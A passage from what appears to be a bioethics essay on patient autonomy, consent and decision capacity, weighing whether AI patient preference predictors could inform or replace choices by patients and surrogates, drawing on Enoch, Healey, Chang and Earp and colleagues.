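But ignoring the finding would be just as wrong. Depression, delirium and strong painkillers can make people act out of character and can also impair capacity. Donaldson's rule is that an unusual choice matters only if there are other reasons to doubt the patient's capacity, in which case it may "tip the balance". Simple arithmetic suggests this is about right. Suppose such a sharp conflict with lifelong values turns up in 60% of patients who lack capacity and 15% of those who have it. (The second figure isn't zero because catastrophic injuries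 also change what people with capacity want.) The finding is then four times as likely if the patient lacks capacity, so it multiplies the odds that he lacks it by four.

| Chance that he lacks capacity, judged without the finding | Chance once the finding is included |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 73% |

If Mr. R. seems clear-headed and the doctors put the chance at 5%, the finding still leaves it well below the 50% that a court would need to exceed. If he is feverish and confused at night and they already put it at 40%, the finding raises it above 50%. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The doctors would also have to check that their starting estimate didn't already reflect the oddness of his request, or they would count the same evidence twice.

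The finding is a good reason to assess someone's capacity carefully, but it does little to show that he lacks it. Under the 2005 Act, an assessor would still have to identify an impairment and show that it left him unable to make the decision. Ben-Moshe suggests that if a Jehovah's Witness suddenly agreed to a transfusion, we would have some reason to ask whether the choice was fully autonomous. A hospital could therefore check whether it was using the finding fairly by seeing whether it flagged out-of-character agreement as well as out-of-character refusals, since flagging only the refusals would test for obedience.

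### Whether sovereignty needs a reason behind it

Defenders of sovereignty face the obvious objection that they just assert it. Feinberg admits that he can't demonstrate it, and hopes that readers will recognize it in their attitudes toward their own lives. Groll asks why it should be wrong to intervene when we are *justified* in believing that a capable person is about to choose badly. This question would come up every day with a very accurate AI system, but Groll calls it hard and leaves it for another occasion.

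One possible answer is that people do better overall under a rule that gives every capable adult the final say, even though some will misuse it. A doctor who followed this rule wouldn't ask whether Bob's refusal was good for Bob, but the rule would exist because it was good for people like him. Groll points out that several philosophers, including Mill and Raz, explain such authority in roughly this way. This explanation does supply a reason for sovereignty, but it makes sovereignty depend again on other people's ignorance, because a different rule might serve people better if AI systems became reliable enough.

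Groll's own suggestion concerns the attitude behind the interference. Eleanor, who owns a company, bans trans fats from its cafeteria for her employees' good, although they all oppose the ban. Zella introduces the same ban because her employees have asked for it and she agrees that it would be good for them. Neither owner thinks she is bound by what her employees want, but only Eleanor seems to wrong them. According to Groll, this is because she sets herself up as a check on the judgment of people who can judge for themselves. They could resent this even if she was right about trans fats, so the explanation doesn't depend on her being fallible. But it doesn't show that avoiding this kind of disrespect is worth a life. Groll has also defended a competent adult's right to be the only person who acts purely for her own good, but *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* denies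 that competent adults have this right.

A defender of sovereignty can reply that nobody has proved the best-decider premise either. We can still compare what the two claims imply. To dialyze C against her will, doctors would have had to sedate her until she was practically unconscious, at least once every five days and perhaps for months. The best-decider premise implies that they should have done so if an AI system were sure enough that it was best for her. That seems harder to accept than an unproven right, though a reader who thinks C's death was a disaster her doctors could have prevented may disagree.

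### Choices that people regret

The other serious objection is that sovereignty protects choices that people will later regret. Feinberg answers by asking us to imagine being the person someone wants to stop. If we had made a factual mistake, we would be glad to have it corrected. If the dispute was about which risks were worth taking, given our own values, we wouldn't want anyone to replace our judgment with theirs. We might also be knowingly giving up some of our own good for another person or a cause. Even if we came to regret the choice, we might not wish that someone had forced us out of it.

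A man who refuses surgery and whose cancer then spreads may regret refusing but still be glad that the decision was his, or he may wish that someone had stopped him. Feinberg can only reply that a right to decide has to include a right to decide foolishly. The man could have asked someone in advance to hold him to an earlier decision, but if he didn't, his regret doesn't show that anyone was entitled to overrule him.

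A critic might add that overruling people can make them more autonomous. If Mr. R. lives, he will live by values he has held for most of his life. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, helps to answer this by distinguishing two kinds of autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say, and non-alienation is living by one's own deep commitments. Suppose Enoch is committed to a diet but is about to give in to a dessert, and his son takes it away. Enoch's meal now fits his commitments better, but he has lost his say over it. Overriding Mr. R. might likewise serve his non-alienation, but it would take away his sovereignty.

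Enoch also thinks that full autonomy requires people to live by their commitments *because* they had the final say. His example is a man who keeps kosher but is tempted by the bacon in a cafeteria. If the owner moves the bacon out of the man's sight and he doesn't take it, he has kept to his commitments and was free to do otherwise, but he did so partly because of where the owner put the bacon. An AI system that knew Mr. R. well could do something similar by raising the subject only after his children had visited. If it instead told him openly about the conflict and he changed his mind after thinking it over, he would be living by his commitments because he had chosen to.

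This gives his doctors another reason to challenge him before they accept his refusal. But the value Enoch describes comes in degrees, so other values can outweigh it. If Mr. R. hears everything his doctors have to tell him and still refuses, they can't give him both kinds of autonomy. We would need a right like the one Feinberg defends to explain why his final say should take priority even then.

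## Why a predicted choice may not count as a choice

A right to the final say clearly protects someone who refuses treatment, but it is harder to see what it protects when everyone knows he would agree. Suppose the man with prostate cancer is under general anesthetic for a repeat biopsy. His latest scan showed that the tumor is growing, and the AI system predicts with certainty that he would sign the consent form for surgery if his urologist waited until he was fully awake and explained everything. She removes his prostate without waking him, which spares him a second anesthetic. When she tells him that afternoon, he agrees that he would have signed and that surgery was right for him.

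On the best-decider premise, she did nothing wrong. She overruled nobody, and he got the treatment he would have chosen, with slightly less risk. Yet most people would think he has a serious complaint, and a court would very likely agree. The example rules out the obvious explanation, that she might have been mistaken about him.

### Consent as an act

A better explanation is that consent changes what other people may do. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a visitor who takes home an ornament from a friend's shelf. The visitor has done nothing wrong if the friend offered it as a gift. Nor has a surgeon who operates on a patient who asked for the operation. The friend and the patient have each released someone from a duty by giving up a claim that others leave their property or body alone. Philosophers call the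 ability to change people's duties in this way a *normative power*. Promising is another example, since it creates a duty.

A power has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch (2017) illustrates this objection in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* with a thirsty person, who gains nothing from water that would have been there in other circumstances. A trial is perhaps a closer comparison. Even if everyone in the courtroom knows how the jury will vote, a guard who locks up the defendant an hour early has no verdict to act on. In the same way, a prediction that the man would sign is excellent evidence of what he would do, but however accurate it is, it isn't consent. He hasn't signed, so his urologist still has a duty not to operate.

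This shows that predicted consent isn't consent, but not why the difference should matter to anyone. Taylor (2013) explains David Owens's answer in *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, a review of Owens's book of the same name. Owens thinks people have an interest in what others are permitted to do to them, as well as in what others do. They have a *permissive interest* in being able to settle by declaration whether an act wrongs them. The man wants the right treatment, but it is also in his interest that surgery would wrong him unless he consented. If a forecast could release his urologist from her duty, he would no longer control this by giving or withholding consent.

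Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, objects that Owens assumes without explanation that our lives go better because unwanted acts count as wrongs, apart from any effect on our health, comfort or control over what happens. By comparison, suppose Sally says that a man wrongs somebody on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because that person has an interest in his not singing. She has explained nothing until she shows how the singing makes the person's life worse. Healey finds it more natural to say that surgery without consent is wrong because patients have a strong interest in controlling their own bodies.

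But acts can be wrong without setting back any such interest. In an example Healey takes from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, an intruder enters your home while you are out, naps in your bed in clean pajamas and a hairnet, and leaves no trace. Healey suggests that you could reasonably reject any principle that allowed this, because of your general interests in privacy and autonomy. You can therefore expect people to stay out, so the intruder wrongs you even though he does no harm this time.

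This explanation works less well if the predictor is perfect. We can reject a rule that lets strangers into our homes partly because some of them would steal or snoop. A rule that let surgeons act on perfectly predicted consent would never lead to an operation the patient would have refused. To reject that rule, we need an interest in something besides getting the treatment we would have chosen.

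Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, suggests what that interest might be. In the paper's example, Mary's husband, Ted, doesn't accept that he needs her consent to have sex with her, but she can raise a physical barrier between them at will. This gives her complete control over what happens, yet something is badly wrong with the marriage, because Ted is stopped only by the barrier and not by her refusal. Healey concludes that people need others to recognize their consent and be guided by it, as well as needing control. The urologist who relies on a forecast does what her patient would have allowed, but she isn't guided by anything he has told her.

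Healey defends this claim mainly for close relationships, so it applies only in part to a surgeon the man has met four times. Still, she is about to do something to his body that he would allow almost nobody else to do, and it doesn't seem excessive for him to want her to act on what he tells her.

Even a real signature isn't enough if someone obtained it by a threat. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a patient's family threatens to cut him off unless he signs. A system that predicted only whether patients would sign would correctly predict his signature but wouldn't detect the threat.

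### The unconscious emergency patient

If consent has to be an act, emergency medicine looks hard to justify. An unconscious woman arrives at a hospital and will die without a blood transfusion. Her doctors would normally need her consent, but surely they may treat her anyway, and the natural reason is that she would have agreed. One objection is that her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. She would have agreed because she wants to live, and that is already a reason to give her blood.

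Enoch answers by comparing patients who need the blood equally and would benefit equally from it.

| Unconscious patient | Answer if awake | Enoch's view of giving blood |
|---|---|---|
| Has no objection to a transfusion | Yes | Permissible |
| Is terrified of needles, and regards the fear as something to overcome | No | Permissible |
| Is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds | No | More problematic, and possibly wrong |

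None of the three patients has made a decision, and all have the same medical need. If only the need mattered, the Christian Scientist's case would be no different from the others. But it is different, so what patients would want matters even when they haven't said it.

The patient who fears needles would also have said no, but Enoch thinks doctors may treat him anyway. His refusal would express a fear he would happily be rid of, while hers would express a commitment she identifies with. A machine that perfectly predicted patients' answers would return "no" for both of them, so doctors who followed it would let him die because he is afraid of needles.

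Enoch is less sure about a Christian Scientist who is just as devout but would have given in to the fear of death and asked for blood. If the patient is awake and asks for it, Enoch thinks his doctors should give it to him. If the patient is unconscious, his deepest commitment is a reason against the transfusion and his predicted answer is a reason for it. Enoch doesn't find either clearly decisive. Anyone who builds a system to predict what patients want will have to decide whether it should predict their deepest commitments or the answers they would give.

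Hypothetical consent can therefore show that a treatment fits someone's deep commitments, but on Enoch's view it can't replace having the final say, because that requires an actual decision. The emergency patient can't decide in time, so her doctors take no decision away from her by acting on what she would want. But the man having a biopsy could decide that afternoon. If he had begun to bleed heavily during the biopsy, his urologist could have operated without asking him, because waiting for his answer would have killed him. This would be true even if her prediction that he would agree were no more accurate than her prediction about the prostate surgery.

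Waiting also carries some risk in the original example, because it means a second anesthetic. But she could have avoided that risk by asking him before the biopsy whether she might go on to remove the prostate. When an expert can foresee that a decision will be needed, getting real consent often takes little more effort than predicting what the person would choose.

### Favors between friends

People often act on what they think others would allow. Someone takes milk from a friend's fridge, or gently touches a sleeping train passenger's arm at the last stop. Enoch suggests that in low-stakes cases like the passenger's, hypothetical consent may be only evidence of something else that makes the act acceptable. In the milk case, the friend may have said "help yourself" years ago, which is real consent in general terms. Neither explanation would justify removing someone's prostate based on a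 prediction that he would agree to it.

You can also wrong someone by acting without asking him, even if you are certain, and right, that he would agree. Enoch mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking while he was away. The man with prostate cancer may feel the same about his operation, so a system would have to predict whether he would mind not being asked, as well as whether he would agree.

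Suppose it also predicted that he wouldn't mind having the decision based on a prediction. That would be enough for the milk, but it doesn't seem enough for surgery. If he had told his urologist in advance to do whatever she thought best, he would have handed over the decision himself. Without that instruction, she has only a prediction of what he would choose and another that he wouldn't mind her relying on it. Sex is an even clearer case. Enoch thinks that once someone has refused sex, no claim about what she would have agreed to in other circumstances could make it permissible.

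Suppose a friend borrows your car whenever an app predicts that you would agree. The app is never wrong, and the friend always refills the tank. You might not mind at first, but after a while you would probably feel that he had stopped treating it as your car. On Healey's account, this is because a friendship depends partly on how friends decide what to do, and this friend no longer considers what you say.

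### When nobody can ask the patient

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe a harder case, in which doctors can't wait for the patient to decide. S, a married woman of 26, has a cardiac arrest at home and suffers severe brain damage. Six months later she depends on tube feeding and is in a persistent vegetative state, in which patients can open their eyes but show no awareness. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

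S's family would normally use substituted judgment. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) quotes a well-known text's instruction that surrogates imagine the patient miraculously waking for a few moments and deciding. The aim is to respect S's former autonomy by deciding according to her values instead of her husband's or her doctors'.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) sets out the usual order of priority. Surrogates should follow what the patient said she wanted, ideally in an advance directive. If she never said, they should work out what she would probably have wanted from her values and past choices. If they know nothing about her values or past choices, they should do what is best for her.

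Directives come first partly because they are good evidence. But Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Writing one is making a decision, like signing a consent form. Suppose S had signed a directive refusing tube feeding, and an AI system trained on her messages gave a 90% chance that she would want to be fed. If the directive were only evidence, her doctors could weigh it against the forecast and might well keep feeding her. If it was her decision, they should stop, unless the directive didn't cover her situation or she had withdrawn it.

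S made no such decision, so her family has to work out what she would have wanted. Studies suggest that surrogates get this wrong about a third of the time. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to help with this, and they later joined Earp and colleagues in proposing a personalized version.

| | Rid and Wendler's predictor | Earp and colleagues' personalized predictor |
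|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A large survey of the public's characteristics and treatment preferences | S's own emails, posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires |
| Method | Estimate what people with S's characteristics usually want | Train a language model further on this material, then ask it what S would want |
| Possible result | Most young women like S would not want tube feeding | S herself would want it |

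Rid and Wendler described three ways to use their predictor. It could give families and doctors something to discuss, set a default that a surrogate could simply reject, or, in the strongest version, set a default that would stand unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. The personalized predictor would also estimate how sure S would be and how much she would want her family involved. The second estimate matters because someone might care more about having her husband decide than about which treatment he chooses, much as Pallikkathayil's colleague cares about being asked.

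### The wrong kind of evidence

Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal think its predictions could be accurate and still fail to respect S, because they rely on other people's preferences. Sharadin compares this to criminal sentencing in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*. A judge shouldn't give someone a longer sentence because people of the same race reoffend more often. The sentence should depend on what makes that person likely to reoffend. Similarly, doctors shouldn't decide whether to keep feeding S by looking up what other women of her age and background want.

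The comparison has some merit, but a longer sentence burdens the offender to protect other people, while the predictor is meant to get S what she would want. Her relatives may also have little evidence of their own. A husband who has never discussed tube feeding with his wife may guess from what most people want, or from what he would want himself. If he knows that she always said she would fight for every day, that should outweigh the survey. Otherwise, ignoring the survey would not obviously show her more respect.

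Earp and colleagues designed the personalized predictor to meet this objection, but Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it can't. The predictor is supposed to be accurate and based on the patient's expressed values. If S's messages reveal what she would want, her family would do better to read them, because training a model on them discards useful context, such as when she wrote a remark, to whom, and whether she was joking. If her messages reveal nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people. It might link horror films and Chinese takeout with refusing life support. Her family would again have a guess based on population data, but written in S's style, which makes it more misleading than an open appeal to statistics.

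Marchegiani would instead build a system that searches the patient's digital records for relevant statements. It would show them word for word, with their dates and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements mean.

This argument leaves out evidence that is informative only when combined. The interviews by Park and colleagues showed that people often reveal an answer without stating it. S may never have mentioned feeding tubes, but she may have written for years about her faith, her dislike of hospitals and her grandmother's dementia. A search could find these passages, but her husband and parents, who already disagree, would still have to weigh them.

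Marchegiani is right, though, that S's family could not tell where a fluent answer in her style came from. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could give reasons. In their example, a man called John wrote in an email that he would never want to be kept alive in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke. Marchegiani's search system could find the same email, and John's family could open it and judge how seriously he meant it. The two proposals could be combined in a predictor that shows the passages supporting its forecast and warns the family when there are none.

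Another of Sharadin's objections to the personalized version is that language models are trained to predict the next word, which gives us no more reason to expect them to predict medical preferences than to expect a climate model to do so. This objection has weakened, because language models can now predict many of an individual's survey answers, though they do worse on choices with real consequences. Sharadin also points out that trivial changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. Earp and colleagues accept that this would need systematic testing.

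The moral objection is that a system rewarded for accurate predictions can succeed by making people more predictable, as video recommendation systems may do. The objection is weak in S's case, because a model built from her old messages can't change what she wanted when she wrote them. It is much stronger against a system that advises people for years while they can still make their own decisions.

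### What a predictor should predict

In the 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues answer every published critic they knew of. Their main reply is that predictions should be compared with what surrogates can do now. Some critics would rather spend the money on encouraging people to write advance directives. Earp and colleagues respond that decades of effort have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions. That is a good reason to try something else for people who have left no instructions, but it doesn't make a forecast equal to a directive.

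Other critics fear that families will find it hard to challenge a numerical prediction. Earp and colleagues reply that using the predictor should be optional unless the patient is known to have wanted it, and that people should remain responsible for the decision. But S's husband might find it hard to decline. If her parents wanted to see the prediction and he didn't, they might suspect him of avoiding the answer.

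The philosopher Ben Schwan raised the more basic question of whether the predictor should identify the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the second, so even their predictor isn't meant to forecast what she would actually choose. They agree with Enoch that a patient's fear of needles shouldn't stop doctors from giving her medicine through a drip while she is unconscious.

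This makes the proposal easier to defend but harder to test. The usual tests compare a system's predictions with people's own answers, so a system that correctly set aside someone's fear of needles would be marked wrong, because the person would have refused. The change also makes it easier for designers and doctors to dismiss an inconvenient wish as superficial. For S, that risk may be worth taking if the alternative is a guess. A patient who can speak, by contrast, can tell her doctors whether she is refusing because of a fear she would like help with or because of something she believes.

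### What surrogates and patients think

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Asked about a tool that would predict a patient's choice from data on similar patients, 21 supported the idea, provided that it made surrogates' predictions more accurate. One said that "Two heads are better than one", and another liked having a starting point. The other five said they wouldn't use the tool because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

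Even supporters of the predictor wanted surrogates to decide how to use it, so people can approve of a predictor without being willing to be bound by it. Some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictor would be biased against minority groups. The sample was small, and clinicians at four hospitals had referred the participants, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

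Patients also seem to like the idea of using predictors. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 1,169 patients, in which 78.9% would want a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. But Howard and colleagues found that patients and surrogates disagree about whose preferences should determine how to make the decision, including whether to use a predictor.

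A surrogate has a weaker claim to the final say than a patient deciding for himself. The man with prostate cancer can refuse good advice because the decision concerns his own body. S's husband is deciding about her body, so he can't justify ignoring strong evidence of her wishes on the grounds that the choice is his. He may still have good reasons to want the final say, since S might have wanted him to decide, and he may notice that the predictor has misread a private joke. Those reasons depend on her wishes and on what he knows about her, and a forecast could be relevant to both.

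A calculation supports using a predictor as a second opinion. Suppose S's husband has a 68% chance of being right about whether she would want tube feeding, and a predictor has a 75% chance. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that yes and no seem equally likely before we hear from either.

| | How often this happens | Chance that the predictor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Husband and predictor agree | 59% | 86% |
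| Husband and predictor disagree | 41% | 59% |

Always following the predictor would be right 75% of the time, and asking the husband as well doesn't raise that average. But his answer helps everyone judge how confident to be. If he and the predictor agree, the doctors have fairly good evidence of what S would want. If they disagree, the predictor is only a little more likely to be right than wrong, and the family should look for more evidence before anyone removes the feeding tube. In practice, the two would probably make some of the same errors, since both might rely on the same things S had said, so their agreement would be weaker evidence.

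### Why success with incapacitated patients doesn't carry over

Accuracy matters so much for S because she can't make a decision that others could respect. If a predictor raised the chance of giving her what she would have wanted from 68% to 90%, that gain would be a very strong reason to use it, because she would not lose any say she could otherwise have had. Doctors should still pay attention to anything a less severely injured patient can express. But if a patient is delirious today and likely to recover by Thursday, and the treatment can wait until then, the doctors should wait and let the patient decide.

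A predictor's success with S would not by itself justify using it for patients who can decide for themselves, because that success would mean only that it did better than other people's guesses about her. When the man with prostate cancer signs the form, he is making a choice, not guessing what he would choose if asked. His signature permits his urologist to operate, which no forecast could do while he was able to answer.

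A very accurate forecast would still be useful to him. His hospital could reserve an operating room, and his urologist could prepare for the questions he was likely to ask. She could also tell him that the system had predicted he would choose surgery, preferably after he had said what he thought, so that the forecast didn't influence his answer. If he then said no, the forecast would be a reason to check that he had understood the options, but not to treat him as if he had said yes.

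## How choosing shapes the values a person has

Choosing may help to form the man's values, whereas a forecast of what he will choose assumes that he already has them and the AI system only needs to discover them. The *developmental claim* is that people get better at judging what matters to them by making choices, and worse at it when someone or something else chooses for them. The *constitutive claim* is that a person's existing values leave some choices open, and that the person creates the answer by choosing.

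Neither claim depends on the AI system making mistakes. A better system makes the developmental worry more pressing, because people have more reason to rely on it. And if the constitutive claim is true, even a perfect system would sometimes have no existing value to find, because the person has not yet made the choice that would form it.

### Judgment that needs practice

Mill thought that people develop their judgment and moral preferences by making choices. In a passage that Brendan McCord quotes in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Mill wrote that perception, judgment and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice", and compared them to muscles. He thought that someone who merely follows custom gets no practice in recognizing or wanting what is best.

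McCord thinks Sunstein notices this part of Mill's argument but leaves it out of his case for Choice Engines. A car buyer who accepts an engine's recommendation may get a better car than she would have picked, but she hasn't weighed the options herself. Doing this once hardly matters. If she does it with every important choice for ten years, McCord expects her to keep the freedom to opt out but lose the judgment she would need to use it well.

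McCord also describes a *constitutional drift*, in which the job of setting priorities moves from the person to the system. To correct people's biases, a Choice Engine must first classify some of their reactions as biases. If a patient can't bear to live with an untreated cancer, the engine could treat this as a value to respect or a fear to correct. A patient who accepts the engine's answer may feel that he is becoming more rational. His later preferences will then partly reflect its earlier recommendations, so the engine will predict him better each year. This wouldn't show that the engine understood him, because he would have been moving toward its model of him.

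In the worked example, this could reverse the case for letting the man with prostate cancer decide. Once he understood the facts fully, he scored 0.855 and the AI system 0.76. If ten years of following recommendations lowered his chance of being right about his own values from 0.90 to 0.78, he would score 0.74. The system's score would be unchanged at 0.76, but under the best-decider premise, the system should now decide.

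Nobody has shown that such a drop happens, and the evidence McCord cites is about other skills. In one study, high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams they took without it. Schoolwork has right answers that students learn to reach by themselves. Knowing how much you would mind incontinence may not be a skill in the same sense, although noticing that you are exaggerating a fear or avoiding a question probably is.

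Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, call this kind of loss "autonomy atrophy" and think people may overrate its seriousness. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will ruin people's memories. Writing may have weakened them, but people with books can think about far more than people without them. Allen and colleagues argue that some loss of unaided skill is acceptable if patients with AI support make better decisions than they did alone.

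That is a good reply when everyone agrees on what a better decision is, but it is less convincing if the patient has also lost some of his ability to say what "better" means for him. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations, makes about the right distinction here. Someone who has GPS isn't harmed by losing the ability to navigate by the stars, but is harmed by losing a skill they need to sense what they value.

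### Choices that a person's values leave open

The philosopher Ruth Chang is the main defender of the constitutive claim. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, imagines a patient who has to choose between a week of severe pain and a year of medium-strength headache. The patient might judge that neither is less painful overall. It would be natural to conclude that the two are equally painful, but there is a way to check. If they were equal, a slight improvement to either should make it the better option. Applied to the man with prostate cancer, the check goes like this:

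1. He has heard all the facts, and he prefers neither surgery nor surveillance.
2. He would rather have surgery with a 19% risk of leakage than surgery with a 20% risk.
3. He still doesn't prefer the slightly safer surgery to surveillance.
4. So the original options weren't equally good by his lights, because if they had been, the improvement would have tipped the balance.

Chang says that such options are *on a par*. They are close enough overall that neither is better, but too different in kind to be equal. The man's reasons don't settle the choice, but he can then *commit*. If he puts himself behind the physical side of his marriage, say, he gives himself a reason for surveillance that he didn't have before. Commitments of this sort can settle the choice only where his other reasons are on a par, so he can't make just anything right in this way. He can withdraw a commitment later, or he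 can make none and *drift*, for example by taking whichever treatment is easiest to arrange. Chang considers drifting rational too.

Suppose that before the man decides, an AI system reports that he favors surveillance. The report may correctly predict what he will do, perhaps because men like him usually follow their urologist's recommendation. But he has not yet formed a preference for either treatment, so the report is false as a description of his values, and giving the system another ten years of his messages would not correct it.

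The design of many AI systems makes this mistake likely. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a system that adds up weighted scores always ranks one option above the other or rates them equal. Some systems instead list every option that no other option beats on all counts. Both treatments would be on that list, but so would both options in many choices where the man has a clear preference, so the list doesn't show which choices are hard. Wang thinks engineers could probably solve this problem, and treats language models separately because they can at least describe a choice as hard.

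Hard choices also distort the accuracy figures. Suppose 20% of a person's decisions are hard in Chang's sense, and a value model matches half of those by luck. If it matches 80% of all the decisions, it must match 87.5% of the others. The model is then more accurate than its score suggests when the person has a preference, and its mismatches on the hard decisions aren't really errors about the person's values.

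A serious rival to the constitutive claim is that the man does have a preference but can't make it out. He would then give the same answers to the check, so the check alone can't settle the matter. Chang replies that people can find a comparison hard even when they are the authorities on it, such as which of two desserts tastes better to them now. If ignorance doesn't explain those cases, it needn't explain the others. According to Wang, most philosophers who work on the subject agree that some choices are hard for reasons other than ignorance, while a minority think ignorance is always the reason. If the minority is right, an accurate value model could identify the preference the man has missed. Chang's reply seems weaker for prostate treatment than for dessert, because the man can't experience fifteen years of each option before he compares them.

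### Who should settle an open choice

Even if Chang is right, it does not follow that the man should be the one to choose. If surgery and surveillance are on a par, nobody can choose worse than he would, not even an AI system that tosses a coin, so the best-decider premise gives no reason to prefer one chooser over another.

Raskoff (2022), in *Nudges and hard choices*, argues that when people settle how to trade one value against another, they are also deciding what kind of person to be. Raskoff calls this *formative autonomy*. In one of the paper's examples, a student can't decide between medicine and philosophy, so her academic adviser enrolls her in the premedical courses and tells her that she is free to cancel. She may become a doctor and even grow to like it, but she will never have decided which life mattered more to her. Raskoff objects that the adviser settled a question that was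 the student's to settle, but doesn't claim that she is worse off.

Many medical choices could be like this. Raskoff discusses experiments by Halpern and colleagues in which seriously ill patients completed advance directives. Some forms had comfort care preselected and others had life-extending care, and patients tended to keep the preselected option. When the researchers told them about the manipulation, none of them changed their choices. Gorin and colleagues later argued that this supports using such defaults, because patients without a settled view lose nothing by being steered. Raskoff draws the opposite conclusion, because these patients still have a view to settle.

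The experiments don't prove that the patients' options were on a par. Some patients may have been indifferent, or too tired to fill in the form again, and the gamblers in Las Vegas showed that the form of a question can produce a preference. But a value model trained on these directives would learn preferences that the forms had produced, and the patients' willingness to stand by their choices would seem to confirm that the model was right.

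Formative autonomy covers fewer cases than sovereignty because it applies only when the man's values favor neither treatment. In those cases his urologist has no grounds for calling either choice a mistake, so the question of deference doesn't arise. If his values clearly favor surveillance and he asks for surgery in a panic, parity gives her no reason to go along with him. But it does give her a reason to doubt her own judgment, because a choice that looks wrong by the values he had last month may be right by a commitment he has made since.

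### Experiences that change what people want

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different problem, which is that some choices change what we care about in ways we can't fully anticipate (Sebo and Paul, 2021, *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*). Her best-known example is having a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a transformative experience teaches someone what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and changes their core preferences or goals.

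In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) separates Paul's argument into two difficulties. People can't assign a value to an experience before they know what it is like, and they don't know whether to judge it by the preferences they have now or by those they will have afterward. Neither difficulty is the same as parity. Paul thinks becoming a parent changes a person, while Chang thinks committing to become one already does.

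Some medical treatments fit Paul's description. Chang recounts the case of Mike May, who had an operation that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. While blind, May had been a record-breaking downhill skier and had invented a GPS system for blind people. After the operation, he had trouble recognizing a can of Coke, or holding a conversation with someone while looking at them. An AI system with reports from everyone who had had the operation might have told him more about life with partial sight than he could imagine for himself, although Paul doubts that testimony can convey what such an experience is like. But even if the system had perfectly described the preferences May had while blind and those he would have with sight, it couldn't have determined from those descriptions which preferences should count.

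This is also a problem for Choice Engines. Sunstein usually evaluates an intervention by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) concede that this test gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that looking at welfare directly might settle some of these cases. The table compares what an accurate AI system could contribute to each problem.

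| What is missing before the choice | What an accurate AI system could add |
|---|---|
| A preference between options that are on a par | A prediction of what the person will do, and perhaps a warning that the choice is open |
| Knowledge of what the outcome will be like | Reports from people who have been through it |
| A single set of preferences to judge by | A description of the preferences before and after, but no reason to favor either |

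Chang doubts that many experiences are too new for people to know beforehand what they will be like. For the man with prostate cancer, the change in his preferences is probably the more serious difficulty. He cares a good deal about sex now and may care less two years after surgery, so a system that aims at his future contentment would be serving preferences that the surgery had helped to create.

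### AI that helps people form their values

Allen and colleagues think a language model could help patients with this work. Under their proposal, a patient would first discuss his goals with his doctor, then talk to an AI system at home for as long as he liked, to understand the treatment and work out how his general values apply to it. The system would send the doctor a report on the patient's questions and concerns, and the doctor would discuss anything unresolved with him before asking for consent. Patients who worry about wasting a doctor's time might ask the system questions they would otherwise keep to themselves.

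Allen and colleagues see that the same conversation could take the decision away from him. If a system asks "How much longer life would make up for leakage?", it implies that he should trade one for the other. It may also sum up his values while he is still forming them, and so resolve his uncertainty too early. They suggest that the system offer several ways of weighing conflicting values, ask patients for their own reasoning, and leave room for preferences to form.

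It is hard to tell whether such a system is helping patients or steering them. Patients who use it may choose differently from those who don't, but we would also expect that if it helped them understand their options. Allen and colleagues therefore propose other tests: whether a patient's choice fits the values he stated earlier, whether he stands by it later, and whether he can explain it by his own priorities. A system that had shaped both his stated values and his choice could do well on all three. The advance directives in Halpern's experiments would have passed the second test, even though the default had influenced the choices.

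A better test would give similar patients different versions of the conversation, for example one that begins with survival and another that begins with side effects. If the two groups finish with different values, the order of the questions is partly determining what the patients decide.

Ji (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Ji borrows the term *opting* from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. It means knowingly making a life-changing and often irreversible decision, aware of the life it rules out. People can also drift into a new life in small steps, or be pushed into a new outlook without really agreeing to it. Ji worries that AI systems can make drifting or being pushed feel like opting, because a confident recommendation hides how uncertain the future is and how much the person might change.

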